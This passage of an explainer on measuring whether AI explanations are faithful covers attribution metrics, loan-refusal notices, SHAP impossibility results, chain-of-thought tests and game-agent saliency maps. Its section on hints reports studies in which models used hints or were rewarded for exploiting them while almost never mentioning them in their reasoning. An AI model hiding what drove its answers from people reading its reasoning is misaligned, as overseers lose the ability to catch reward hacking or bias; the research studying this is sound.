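Tables of data have the same problem. Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, used five datasets and trained a logistic regression model and a small neural network on each. They explained every model with three attribution methods, each with four different baselines, and ranked the explanations using three metrics:

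- The area under an ablation curve, which resembles a deletion curve but tracks the model's performance instead of its score for one input.
- The prediction gap, which is the average change in the output, ignoring its sign, when the tester adds noise to the k most important features.
- The bottleneck distance, which measures how much a set of explanations resembles the sets from other methods.

Barr and colleagues computed rank correlations between these metrics and found little agreement. They also tested the metrics on explanations whose correct order, from most to least faithful, they knew. They started with the true contributions for a logistic regression model on synthetic data, then assigned a growing fraction of the explanations to the wrong inputs. Only the ablation score got steadily worse as that fraction grew. The bottleneck distance barely distinguished between the explanations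 until half of them were wrong, and the prediction gap didn't follow the correct order.

The prediction gap also depended heavily on k. For a network that classified emails as spam, one baseline for integrated gradients ranked first when k was 11 or less, another when k was between 12 and 41, and a third when k was larger. Barr and colleagues note that there is no theoretical basis for choosing k.

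How much the metrics agree also depends on the explanation method. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth et al., 2024) compared 17 methods using 20 metrics of faithfulness, stability and simplicity. For some methods, including a version of SHAP, the metrics usually agreed on the method's rank significantly more than random rankings would. For others, including gradient × input and DeepLIFT, the metrics agreed significantly more than random rankings in only about 27% of cases on images.

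Written explanations are no easier to score. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning* (2026) applied two faithfulness metrics to written explanations for commonsense questions, using four language models. The metrics disagreed on whether an explanation passed in 48% of cases on average, about as often as two coin flips would differ. In roughly two thirds of these conflicts, the same metric passed the explanation, so the disagreement may be partly because one metric is stricter.

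### What a metric has to fix

Shanklin and colleagues argue that many of these conflicts come from choices built into the metrics. They write a faithfulness metric as

Faith(e; x, s) = 𝒜_{ω∼ν} [ ℓ(ω; s) ]

where e is the explanation, x the input and s the model's score. The formula has three parts:

- The distribution ν determines which comparisons the tester makes. Each comparison ω gives an altered input x′.
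- The assessment rule ℓ determines which response counts in the explanation's favour, using only the scores s(x) and s(x′).
- The aggregation rule 𝒜 combines the assessments into one number, usually by taking their average.

Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight existing metrics in this form, with the signs arranged so that higher is always better. Four of them show how the parts vary:

| Metric | Altered input x′ | Assessment | Aggregation |
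|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | x − I, for a random change I | −( s(x) − s(x′) − φᵀ(x − x′) )² | average |
| Comprehensiveness | x without the rationale | s(x) − s(x′) | only one comparison |
| AOPC | x without the top k features, for several values of k | s(x) − s(x′) | average |
| Prediction gap | x with noise in the top k features, for several values of k | size of s(x) − s(x′), ignoring its sign | average |

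Suppose a classifier gives a film review a 0.9 probability of being negative, and removing the word "dreadful" lowers this to 0.3. If the rationale is that one word, its comprehensiveness is the drop of 0.6. If an attribution gives "dreadful" 0.5, the infidelity score for the same removal is −(0.6 − 0.5)² = −0.01. Raising the attribution to 0.6 would improve the infidelity score to 0 but leave comprehensiveness unchanged, because comprehensiveness doesn't use the attribution's value. Both metrics use the same altered input and model response but score the explanation differently.

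Ignoring the sign can also reverse a result. If removing a word raises the label's probability from 0.7 to 0.9, comprehensiveness is −0.2, which counts against a rationale containing that word, but the prediction gap ignores the sign, so it is 0.2 and counts in the rationale's favour. Either measure could be reasonable, depending on whether the explanation is meant to list the evidence for the label or everything that affected it.

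The formula doesn't cover ROAR, because ROAR trains new models and the formula assumes that the model stays fixed.

### Three possible causes

The simplest explanation for the disagreement is that the metrics all estimate the same quantity, but with different measurement errors. If so, they should agree better when testers use more images, average over more random changes or create more realistic inputs. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) recommends repeating a measurement and correlating the two sets of results, and checking whether scores are consistent across subsets of the data. Some of the disagreement looks like measurement error, since the two removal orders agreed much better once Rong and colleagues filled the gaps using neighbouring pixels.

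But error can't be the whole explanation. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency ranked rationales differently in the earlier three-feature model, where every score was exact.

Metrics may also disagree because people use the word "faithful" for different properties. One person might call an explanation faithful if the model's internal computation runs through the inputs it names, and another if removing those inputs lowers the score. The best evidence for this would be people disagreeing about an explanation even though they agree on how the model responds to every possible input. This could happen with two networks that give the same outputs but compute them in different ways. Some metrics seem to measure something other than faithfulness, which is why Gevaert and colleagues exclude ROAR from their comparison. The bottleneck distance measures how much explanations resemble each other, so if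 most of the candidates are bad, it will probably favour a bad one.

Shanklin and colleagues prefer a third account, in which faithfulness is one requirement that is incompletely specified. An explanation is faithful if what it claims about the model is accurate, but a list of words could mean either that the model needed those words or that they were enough. If this account is right, the disagreement should disappear once people settle on a claim. The three-feature model, for example, didn't need x₁, but x₁ was enough for most of the score. These findings are compatible because they concern different claims.

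This account fits the eight metrics well, but that is likely given the formula, which covers only metrics that compare the model's scores on different inputs. It excludes the view that faithfulness depends on the model's internal computation. Low correlations between metrics don't help to show whether they measure different properties or test different claims, because either would produce low correlations.

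How a tester should handle disagreement between metrics depends on its cause. Klein and colleagues recommend ranking explanation methods with many metrics and reporting the average rank and its spread. Averaging makes sense if the metrics are noisy estimates of one quantity. If they test different claims, the average doesn't test any one of them, though a large spread is still a useful warning.

A 2025 study by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, quoted by Shanklin and colleagues, is more pessimistic, concluding that some metrics "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". A metric can test the right claim and still be too noisy to use, so a tester also needs to check it on explanations of known quality, as Barr and colleagues did. In *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, Chan, Kong and Liang propose a similar check called diagnosticity, which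 is how often a metric scores a faithful explanation above a random one.

### Reasons for refusing a loan

Shanklin and colleagues use American credit law to show how a practical setting can narrow the choice of metric. A lender that refuses someone credit must tell them the principal reasons. The official interpretation of the rules requires these reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". One purpose is to discourage discrimination, which wouldn't work if lenders could give a harmless reason in place of the real one. Another is to help applicants correct errors and improve their applications.

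Nair and colleagues, at the bank Wells Fargo, proposed choosing the reasons with Shapley values. Their method divides the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile among factors such as credit history, and the notice lists the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues showed that, for notices of a fixed length, this is equivalent to choosing the notice that does best on a metric of the form above. The metric's comparisons replace groups of the applicant's factors with the reference's values. Its assessment pairs the fall in the score with the fraction of the listed factors that are in the group, and its aggregation rule is a correlation.

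The setting can largely justify the choice of reference profile. A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, and the applicant wants to know where it fell short. Both are reasons to use a reference profile that only just qualifies. Nair and colleagues' method allows this, but their illustration uses a much stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile on every measure. The official interpretation accepts comparison with applicants at or slightly above the passing score, but it also accepts comparison with the average of all applicants, so the law permits a reference near the threshold without requiring one.

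The setting doesn't determine how to treat factors that interact. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4 to the applicant's score (the log-odds of default), but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5, regardless of the other factors. Shapley values split the 4 equally, giving credit history and credit use 2 each, so a notice with two reasons would list late payments and recent applications. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the lender had the wrong figure for credit use, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

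Comprehensiveness and sufficiency also favour different notices here, if removing a factor means giving it the reference's value:

| Reasons listed | Average Shapley share (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments, recent applications | 2.75 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Late payments, credit use | 2.5 | 7 | 6.5 |
| Credit history, credit use | 2 | 4 | 5.5 |

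The two reasons in the Shapley notice score best of any pair on sufficiency, but late payments and credit use score better on comprehensiveness. The rules don't specify which metric matters more, because a lender must identify the principal reasons but need not explain how each one affected the score.

Ranking each factor by the effect of correcting it alone would help this applicant. But when either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty, this ranking would give neither any credit, as in the earlier two-feature model. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender using Shapley shares still has to justify how those shares divide joint effects.

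### Matching the test to the claim

A tester can start by writing down what the explanation is supposed to tell its reader, and then choose a test that could prove it wrong:

| Claim | Suitable test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| "These inputs were needed" | Comprehensiveness or deletion | Misses inputs that others can replace |
| "These inputs were enough" | Sufficiency or insertion | Replaces most of the input, so the result may be out-of-distribution |
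| "The other inputs didn't matter" | Add noise to the other inputs and measure the change in the output | Depends on the kind and amount of noise |
| "These weights predict small changes" | Infidelity with small random changes | Doesn't test large changes |
| "These weights predict the effect of removing groups of inputs" | Infidelity or sensitivity-n with groups of that size | One number per input can't describe interactions |
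| "A different realistic value would have changed the decision" | Counterfactual change | Covers only the values tried |

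## Do the inputs an explanation names change the decision when they are altered?

Counterfactual agreement measures how well the inputs an explanation names coincide with the inputs whose realistic alteration changes the decision. Each trial alters one input and answers two questions: whether the explanation named the input, and whether the decision changed. Suppose 100 trials give this invented result:

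| | Decision changed | Decision stayed the same | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation named the input | 12 | 20 | 32 |
| Explanation didn't name it | 18 | 50 | 68 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The explanation and the test agree in 12 + 50 = 62 trials. But an explanation that named no inputs would agree with the test in 70, because most of the inputs made no difference to the decision.

Raw agreement therefore needs a correction for chance. The explanation named 32% of the inputs, and 30% of the inputs were influential. If naming had nothing to do with influence, both answers would be yes in 0.32 × 0.30 = 9.6% of trials and no in 0.68 × 0.70 = 47.6%, for an expected agreement of 57.2%. Cohen's kappa is the fraction of the distance from chance to perfect agreement that the explanation covers:

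κ = (0.62 − 0.572) / (1 − 0.572) = 0.11

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

The explanation named only 12 of the 30 influential inputs (40%), so a reader using it to find influences would miss most of them. Of the 32 inputs it named, 37.5% were influential, compared with 26% of those it didn't name. This difference could be due to chance, since a gap at least this large in either direction would appear in about a quarter of such experiments if naming and influence were unrelated.

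The result applies only to the alterations tried. Changing one input at a time misses redundant inputs, such as x₁ and x₂ in the three-feature model.

### What attributions can't predict

Bilodeau and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that attributions from complete and linear methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, can fail entirely to predict the results of these trials. A method is complete if it always passes the sum check, and linear if its attribution for a sum of two models is the sum of their attributions.

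Two models that each use only one feature, the number of credit cards an applicant holds, show the problem. The applicant has four cards, and the baseline is zero.

| Cards | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from model A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Score from model B | 0 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

Completeness forces the attribution to be 4 − 0 = 4 for both models, but a fifth card would raise model A's score and lower model B's. Nobody could tell which would happen from the attribution alone. The same problem can occur with many features. When a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's SHAP value or integrated gradient depends only on that feature's own function, which can also rise up to the current input and fall beyond it.

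The theorem treats the reader as testing a hypothesis, such as "a small increase in this feature raises the output". In the worst case over the possible models, the probability that the reader answers yes when the hypothesis is true and the probability that the reader answers no when it is false add up to at most 1. A reader who ignored the attribution and tossed a coin would also get a total of 1.

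The result needs two assumptions. The class of models must be rich enough to include functions that bend between the baseline and the input, as model B does, and neural networks easily satisfy this. At least one baseline value must also lie outside the small region the question is about. If the baseline for the credit-card models were five cards, the attribution would be −1 for model A and 1 for model B, which would reveal the direction of the change.

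This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that SHAP fails on a typical trained network. It also doesn't cover methods that aren't both complete and linear, such as plain gradients, which do describe the effect of a very small change. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the exact question and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. For the credit-card question, one run with five cards is enough.

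*VARSHAP* (2025) accepts that SHAP depends on the model's behaviour far from the input and proposes a local alternative based on variance. *InstaSHAP* (2025) argues that one can easily answer the theorem's questions from SHAP values by reading them as an additive model, a sum of functions of the features. In the credit-card example, the SHAP value for model B is 4 at four cards and 3 at five, so comparing the two shows the fall. But this uses explanations of several inputs, while the theorem is about what one can learn from a single explanation.

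*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) also recommends looking at several SHAP values, for example by plotting one patient's value for age alongside those of the 50 most similar patients. It cites a 2025 result by Günther and colleagues that SHAP values are uninformative without further assumptions about the model, but become informative if they are guaranteed to be stable, meaning that each value can move only a limited amount within a region. The values add up to the output minus a constant, so the output can't move further than the sum of those limits. A guarantee that the SHAP value moves by at most 0.5 per card would rule out both model A and model B. Even then, the plot can mislead if features interact.

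SHAP scores can mislead even when the model is Lipschitz continuous, a form of smoothness in which the output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) constructs models with this property whose SHAP scores are misleading by a standard taken from formal logic, and the error can be arbitrarily large.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that one number per feature can't describe some simple functions with a single group of correlated features. These functions are much simpler than the models the theorem requires. The paper suggests giving attributions to groups of features instead. This could help with the redundant pair in the three-feature model, because x₁ and x₂ have a clear effect when treated as one unit.

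### Inserting words and changing concepts

A language model can explain its answer in ordinary sentences, either after giving it (a post-hoc explanation) or before (a chain of thought). The model can use a chain of thought to work out the answer. Both kinds of explanation name things that supposedly mattered, without giving each input a number, and a tester can alter those things to see whether the answer changes.

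Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, introduced a test that inserts words into the input:

1. Ask the model for an answer and an explanation.
2. Insert a word, such as an adjective before a noun, and ask again.
3. If the answer changes, check whether the new explanation mentions the inserted word.
4. If it doesn't, count the explanation as unfaithful.

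For example, a model might decide that "A man is playing a guitar" supports the statement "A man is making music", but give a different answer when the first sentence becomes "A man is playing a silent guitar". An explanation of the second answer that mentions only the man would fail because it leaves out "silent". Atanasova and colleagues also tested explanations by building a new input from the stated reasons and checking whether the model gave the same answer.

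The insertion test has two weaknesses that Siegel, Camburu and colleagues (2024) addressed in *The Probabilities Also Matter*. First, an explanation that repeats the whole input will always mention the inserted word, so it can never fail. Second, the test looks only at whether the answer changes, which can be a poor guide to how much the word mattered:

| Probabilities of yes and no before | Probabilities after | Answer changes? | Size of the shift |
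|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51, 0.49 | 0.49, 0.51 | yes | 0.02 |
| 0.95, 0.05 | 0.55, 0.45 | no | 0.40 |

The last column is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities. Siegel and colleagues calculate this distance for many insertions, then correlate it with whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. Faithful explanations should mention words that cause large shifts more often than words that cause small ones.

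Suppose inserting four different words shifts the model's probabilities by 0.6, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. If the explanations mention only the first two words, the correlation between shifts and mentions is 0.94. If they mention only the first and third, it is 0.24. Explanations that always repeat the input get no credit, because the mentions don't vary. But the correlation doesn't measure how often explanations mention the inserted words overall, so explanations that leave out most of the influential words can still score well if they mention the most influential ones. An explanation can also mention a word without giving it as a reason. "The guitar is silent, but that doesn't matter" mentions the inserted word while denying its influence.

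Changing a single word often leaves the same information elsewhere in the question. A question about two job applicants, for example, may indicate a person's gender through a name, several pronouns and a job title. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) therefore changed whole concepts, using a second language model to list the concepts in a question and write realistic versions with one concept changed. They then measured how far each change shifted the distribution of the tested model's answers, and how often that model's explanations implied that the concept had influenced the answer. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these two measures across concepts.

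Measuring each effect separately would require many answers to each question, because a language model's answer can vary each time. Matton and colleagues instead used a Bayesian hierarchical model, which combines evidence from related concepts and questions to make the estimates more stable. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2024 or earlier. On questions designed to reveal social bias, some explanations left out the influence of a person's identity on the answer. On medical questions, some were misleading about which evidence had affected the answer.

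Unlike a single overall score, the method can show what kind of influence an explanation tends to leave out. However, it relies on the second model to change one concept without changing others. If replacing a male applicant with a female one also makes the description of her experience less impressive, the measured effect of gender will include the effect of that weaker description.

### Testing the metrics on edited models

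Chan and colleagues tested metrics for attributions by using random attributions as the unfaithful explanations. Random text doesn't work for testing metrics for written explanations, because almost any metric could reject gibberish. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, instead edited the facts stored in the model.

In one of their examples, they ask a model whether Rihanna is a singer. They edit one copy of the model to identify her as a researcher and another to identify her as a lawyer. Both copies should answer no, but for different reasons. "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" is faithful for the first copy but unfaithful for the second, where a faithful explanation would say she is a lawyer. Both explanations have the same form and support the same answer, so a metric can't distinguish them by checking whether they sound relevant.

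A metric gets 1 point for scoring the faithful explanation higher, half a point for a tie and 0 for scoring it lower. Its diagnosticity is the average over all the pairs, so random scores should give about 0.5. Zaman and Srivastava tested the following metrics:

- Early Answering cuts the chain of thought short, keeping only the first third.
- Filler Tokens replaces the chain of thought with dots.
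- Adding Mistakes inserts an error and has the model continue from there.
- Paraphrasing rewords the chain of thought, which should leave the answer unchanged.
- CC-SHAP compares the input words that contributed to the answer with those that contributed to the explanation.
- Simulatability measures whether the explanation helps another model predict the answer.

Lanham and colleagues introduced Early Answering, Filler Tokens, Adding Mistakes and Paraphrasing in 2023, and Parcalabescu and Frank introduced CC-SHAP the same year. Zaman and Srivastava scored the first three by how much the model's confidence in its original answer fell, with a larger fall meaning a more faithful explanation. They reversed the score for Paraphrasing, so a smaller fall meant a more faithful explanation.

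They used two models, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters and Gemma 2 with 9 billion. Besides fact checking, the tasks included counting the objects in a category and answering questions that took several steps. The diagnosticity scores were:

| Metric | Facts, Qwen | Facts, Gemma | Counting, Qwen | Counting, Gemma | Several steps, Qwen | Several steps, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler Tokens | 0.828 | 0.893 | 0.630 | 0.843 | 0.682 | 0.585 |
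| Early Answering | 0.756 | 0.838 | 0.566 | 0.724 | 0.468 | 0.435 |
| Adding Mistakes | 0.534 | 0.427 | 0.614 | 0.579 | 0.542 | 0.402 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.556 | 0.525 | 0.425 | 0.385 | 0.448 | 0.525 |
| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | 0.559 | 0.598 | 0.539 | 0.506 | 0.442 | 0.488 |
| CC-SHAP, post-hoc | 0.554 | 0.540 | 0.551 | 0.466 | 0.438 | 0.658 |
| Simulatability, post-hoc | 0.501 | 0.507 | 0.499 | 0.500 | 0.502 | 0.512 |

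Filler Tokens was the most reliable metric overall, while several others performed close to chance. A fourth task, on analogies between countries and their cities, gave different rankings. The edits often failed on this task, probably because they contradicted well-known facts about capital cities, and Zaman and Srivastava consider its results unreliable.

They checked the edits using perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. If an edit worked, the explanation that matches it should have lower perplexity than the other one. This was true for nearly all the fact-checking pairs but for fewer than half of the analogies.

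Filler Tokens may have succeeded partly because of how the benchmark works. In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava edited the models by putting the new fact in the prompt, so one explanation agrees with the prompt and the other contradicts it. Suppose the model's confidence in "no" is 0.95 after the first explanation, 0.85 after the second and 0.80 when dots replace either one. Filler Tokens subtracts the confidence with the dots, so the explanations score 0.15 and 0.05. When the same dots replace both explanations, the one that makes the model more confident always gets the higher score. In these experiments that is likely to be the faithful one, but elsewhere an explanation could raise the model's confidence simply by arguing well for the answer.

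Small changes to a metric also changed its results. Replacing the whole chain of thought with one set of three dots, instead of three dots for each character, improved Filler Tokens on every task except counting, where the result was stable. Text cut off in the middle of a sentence is another out-of-distribution input. For Early Answering, ending the shortened text at a sensible point instead narrowed the gap between the two models on every task except analogies.

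A metric that records only whether the answer changed often gives the two explanations the same score. On fact checking with Qwen, the version of Filler Tokens that records only answer changes scored 0.500, while the version that uses the model's confidence scored 0.828. This supports Siegel and colleagues' decision to measure the size of the effect. Scores also depend on how the benchmark treats ties. An earlier draft of *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) gave no points for ties, and Simulatability scored 0.013 on a task where it later scored 0.501. The insertion test scored 0.000 on every task under that rule.

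The published version leaves out the insertion test for a better reason. The test requires the model to write a new explanation after the input changes, but the benchmark supplies two fixed explanations, so it can't establish whether the test works. Most of the benchmark's explanations also came from the researchers. When the models wrote their own, the scores were generally lower, although the differences weren't statistically significant. On counting and analogies, the models' explanations often didn't mention the edited fact.

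Other researchers intervene inside the model, which avoids feeding it strange text. In *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) erase the information in a reasoning step from the model's parameters and measure the effect on its prediction. If the model relied on that information, its answer should change. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses activation patching, which copies internal signals from one run of a model into another, to compare the causes of the answer with those of the explanation. In tests on models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, models with alignment tuning (further training to behave as people want) tended to give more faithful explanations.

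### Hints that models use without mentioning

Another approach is to add a clue whose influence is easy to detect. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, did this with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one experiment, they showed the model several example questions whose correct answer was always option A. In another, the user suggested an answer. When the clues pointed to wrong answers, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points on a set of 13 reasoning tasks. The models wrote arguments for the wrong answers, and only 1 of the 426 explanations the researchers reviewed mentioned the clue.

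Those models answered after a short chain of thought. Reasoning models are trained to write a much longer one, so they might disclose more. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested two of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked each multiple-choice question with and without a hint. The hints included a professor's opinion, an answer hidden in the question's metadata and a message claiming to give unauthorised access to the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged using the hint.

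On average, when a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's explanation mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time. In the table of 100 trials, the explanation named 40% of the influential inputs. The hint test doesn't measure the opposite error, where an explanation names an input that had no influence.

Chen and colleagues also tracked how often a model mentioned hints as they trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct answers to difficult problems. Compared with the starting rate, mentions of hints first rose by 63% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and by 41% on GPQA, a harder set of science questions. The rate then levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA. This kind of training can encourage a model to do useful work in its chain of thought, but it doesn't directly reward reporting every influence on the answer.

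In a further experiment, models were rewarded for choosing the hinted answer even though it was wrong. They learned to do this on more than 99% of the questions, but in five of the six training environments they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. In those five, anyone relying on the chain of thought to catch this kind of cheating would almost always have missed it.

These rates describe models from early 2025 and shouldn't be taken as estimates for current ones. *Lie to Me* (2026) and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) studied open-weight reasoning models, which researchers can download and run themselves. The second paper examines differences between a model's thinking and its final answer. If a model mentions a hint only in its thinking, a developer who reads the thinking will learn about the hint, but a user who sees only the answer won't. Researchers therefore have to specify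 which text a mention rate covers. The rate also depends on how they identify a mention. "The professor is right that it's B" clearly acknowledges a hint, but "B fits the expected answer" might not.

### Does leaving out a hint make an explanation unfaithful?

Some of the answer changes in a hint experiment are unrelated to the hint. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so asking the same question twice can produce different answers. If the second answer happens to match the hint, the tester will wrongly expect the explanation to mention the hint.

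Chen and colleagues correct for this by counting switches to answers that the hint didn't suggest. Suppose 100 questions have four options each, and the model's first answer never matches the hint. After seeing the hint, the model switches to the hinted answer 20 times and to one of the other two options 6 times. If random switches are equally likely to land on any option, about 3 of the 20 were random and the hint caused the other 17, or 85%. If the model mentions the hint in 25% of the 20 cases, the rate among switches that the hint caused is 0.25 / 0.85 = 29%, assuming the model never mentions the hint when it switches at random. The correction can be too small when the hinted answer is more tempting than the other wrong answers. Asking each question many times with and without the hint would give a more direct estimate.

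A hint can also influence the answer indirectly. It may lead the model to look more closely at option B and find a good argument for it. That argument, given in the chain of thought, could then settle the answer, even though the model would not have looked for it without the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) tests for this indirect effect with causal mediation analysis, which separates the part of an effect that passes through an intermediate step.

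In an invented example, a model chooses B 10% of the time without a hint and 70% of the time with one. The tester takes the reasoning the model wrote after seeing the hint, removes the hint from the question, and asks the model to answer using that reasoning. If it now chooses B 60% of the time, 50 points of the hint's 60-point effect can pass through the written reasoning. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* reports that hints can act through the chain of thought in this way even when the text never mentions them.

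This shows that the reasoning can affect the model's decision, but a reader still wouldn't know that the model had seen a hint. If the hint came from a biased user or a leaked answer key, that would be the most important thing to know.

Another objection is that omitting a reason is different from stating a false one. Any explanation has to leave something out, as Jacovi and Goldberg pointed out, and a chain of thought that gives three real reasons but omits a fourth is incomplete, though everything in it may be true. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* concludes only that "the absence of hint words alone does not prove unfaithfulness". But a lack of space doesn't seem to explain the omissions that Chen and colleagues found, because the chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it.

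Whether an omission matters depends on how the reader wants to use the explanation. A reader can verify each step of a mathematical argument without knowing what prompted it, but checking for discrimination requires knowing whether the applicant's gender changed the decision. Task difficulty also matters, because a model can copy a professor's answer without mentioning it but can't easily decode a long puzzle without showing some of the work in its chain of thought. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, Von Arx, Deng and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation METR, gave models clues that took complicated working to use, and the models nearly always wrote that working down.

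## Which output of a policy should an explanation be scored against?

For a classifier, testers usually score an explanation against the probability of the predicted class. For a reinforcement-learning agent, they can score it against the action the agent took, that action's Q-value or advantage, the probabilities of all the actions, or the return the agent later collects. Changing an input can change one of these without changing the others.

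Suppose an agent in a simple game can go left, go right or wait. There is a coin on the left and a monster on the right, and a display shows the score. The Q-values are 3 for going left and 1 for each of the other actions, so the agent goes left. Hiding one object at a time has these invented effects:

| Object hidden | New Q-values (left, right, wait) | New action | Fall in Q-value of left | Fall in advantage of left |
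|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 0, 1, 1 | right or wait | 3 | 2 |
| Monster | 3, 4, 1 | right | 0 | 1 |
| Score display | 0, −2, −2 | left | 3 | 0 |

The advantage here is the Q-value of going left minus the average Q-value of the three actions. (Subtracting the state-value, as in the usual definition, would give the chosen action an advantage of zero whenever an agent always takes the best action.)

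The display affects the Q-value as much as the coin does, and the monster doesn't affect it at all. The coin has the largest effect on the advantage, and the display has none. An explanation of why the agent went left should be scored against the advantage or the action itself, because hiding the coin or the monster changes the action and hiding the display doesn't. The Q-value is the right output for explaining why the predicted return is high.

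### Counting every action or only the chosen one

Greydanus and colleagues scored each blurred patch of a game frame with two formulas, one for the policy and one for the value estimate:

S_π = ½ ‖π(s) − π(s′)‖²

S_V = ½ (V(s) − V(s′))²

Here s is the original frame, s′ is the frame with the patch blurred, and π(s) is the list of the network's outputs, one for each action. The policy formula squares the change in each output, adds up the squares and halves the total. Applied to the Q-values in the invented game, it gives 4.5 for the coin, 4.5 for the monster and ½(3² + 3² + 3²) = 13.5 for the score display. The display gets the highest score because hiding it changes all three Q-values by 3, even though the agent still goes left. If the network instead output action probabilities that depended only on the gaps between the Q-values, the display would score 0.

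*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with a chess position in which the engine Stockfish moves a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it changes the value of every move, so the formulas of Greydanus and colleagues mark it as important. So does a formula from Iyer and colleagues, which measures how much the chosen move's Q-value falls. The policy formula also marks one black pawn as important, because removing that pawn makes a different bishop move better and so changes the policy outputs.

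Puri and colleagues designed SARFA (specific and relevant feature attribution) to leave out both pieces. It first turns the Q-values into proportions that add up to 1, and measures how far the proportion for the chosen action, â, falls:

P(s, â) = exp(Q(s, â)) / Σₐ exp(Q(s, a))

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

It then leaves out â, rescales the proportions for the other actions, and compares them before and after the change using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The final score combines the two results:

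K = 1 / (1 + D_KL)

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

The score is the harmonic mean of K and Δp, so it is low if either is low. In the invented game, hiding the display lowers all the Q-values equally, so Δp and the score are both 0. Hiding the coin lowers the proportion for going left from 0.79 to 0.16 and leaves the other two actions equal, so K is 1 and the score is 0.77. Hiding the monster gives Δp = 0.53 and K = 0.67, for a score of 0.59.

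SARFA gives the monster a lower score partly because hiding it changes how going right compares with waiting. But the monster is a good reason for going left, since the agent would go right without it. Similarly, the black pawn may have nothing to do with whether the trap works, but it helps explain why the engine didn't choose the other bishop move. Whether to include the pawn depends on whether the question is "Why this move?" or "Why this move and not that one?", as with the husky and the shih-tzu.

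SARFA also depends on the units of the reward. Dividing every reward by ten wouldn't change which action is best, but it would cut the coin's score from 0.77 to 0.13 and the monster's from 0.59 to 0.07.

Forty chess players solved 72.41% of their puzzles with SARFA maps, 56.67% with no map and 40.84% with maps from Greydanus et al.'s method. SARFA's maps also agreed best with the pieces that three experts had marked as important in 100 puzzles. This suggests that SARFA's maps were useful and plausible, but neither test measures how the engine chose its moves.

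### Five approaches on four Atari games

Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, scored saliency maps against the Q-value and the advantage separately. They trained a deep Q-network (DQN), which outputs a Q-value for each action, on each of four games. The agents played Breakout and Space Invaders very well but were poor at Pac-Man and Frostbite. The researchers explained 1,000 states from each game using five approaches:

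- Occlusion Sensitivity covers one small square at a time and measures the Q-value of the chosen action.
- Noise Sensitivity is their name for the policy formula of Greydanus and colleagues, which they applied to the Q-values with blurred circles.
- SARFA used black circles in the main experiment.
- RISE covers random parts of the frame.
- LIME covers whole regions of the frame, which they drew in three different ways.

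They tested the maps with insertion only, because they considered deletion too similar to how these approaches make their maps. They restored 84 pixels at a time, or about 1.2% of the input, and at each step recorded the Q-value and the advantage of the action the agent had chosen in the original state. They ran the test once with black as the replacement value and once with random values.

Q-values in Pac-Man ranged from about 1 in some states to about 50 in others, so a few states could dominate the average. Huber and colleagues therefore divided each Q-value by the Q-value for the original state, but left the advantages unchanged. They chose these versions because their standard deviations across 1,000 Pac-Man states were the lowest. This is weak support for the division, since dividing large numbers makes them vary less anyway.

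They also tuned each approach for the insertion test on ten states, trying thousands of combinations of settings but allowing at most three seconds per map. The time limit ruled out some of the best settings. SARFA's tuning score was 7.03 with circles of radius 1, but each map took 12 seconds, so they used a radius of 2, which scored 1.46.

The table gives the best approach for each test and its average area under the insertion curve, with the result for random maps in brackets. Higher values are better.

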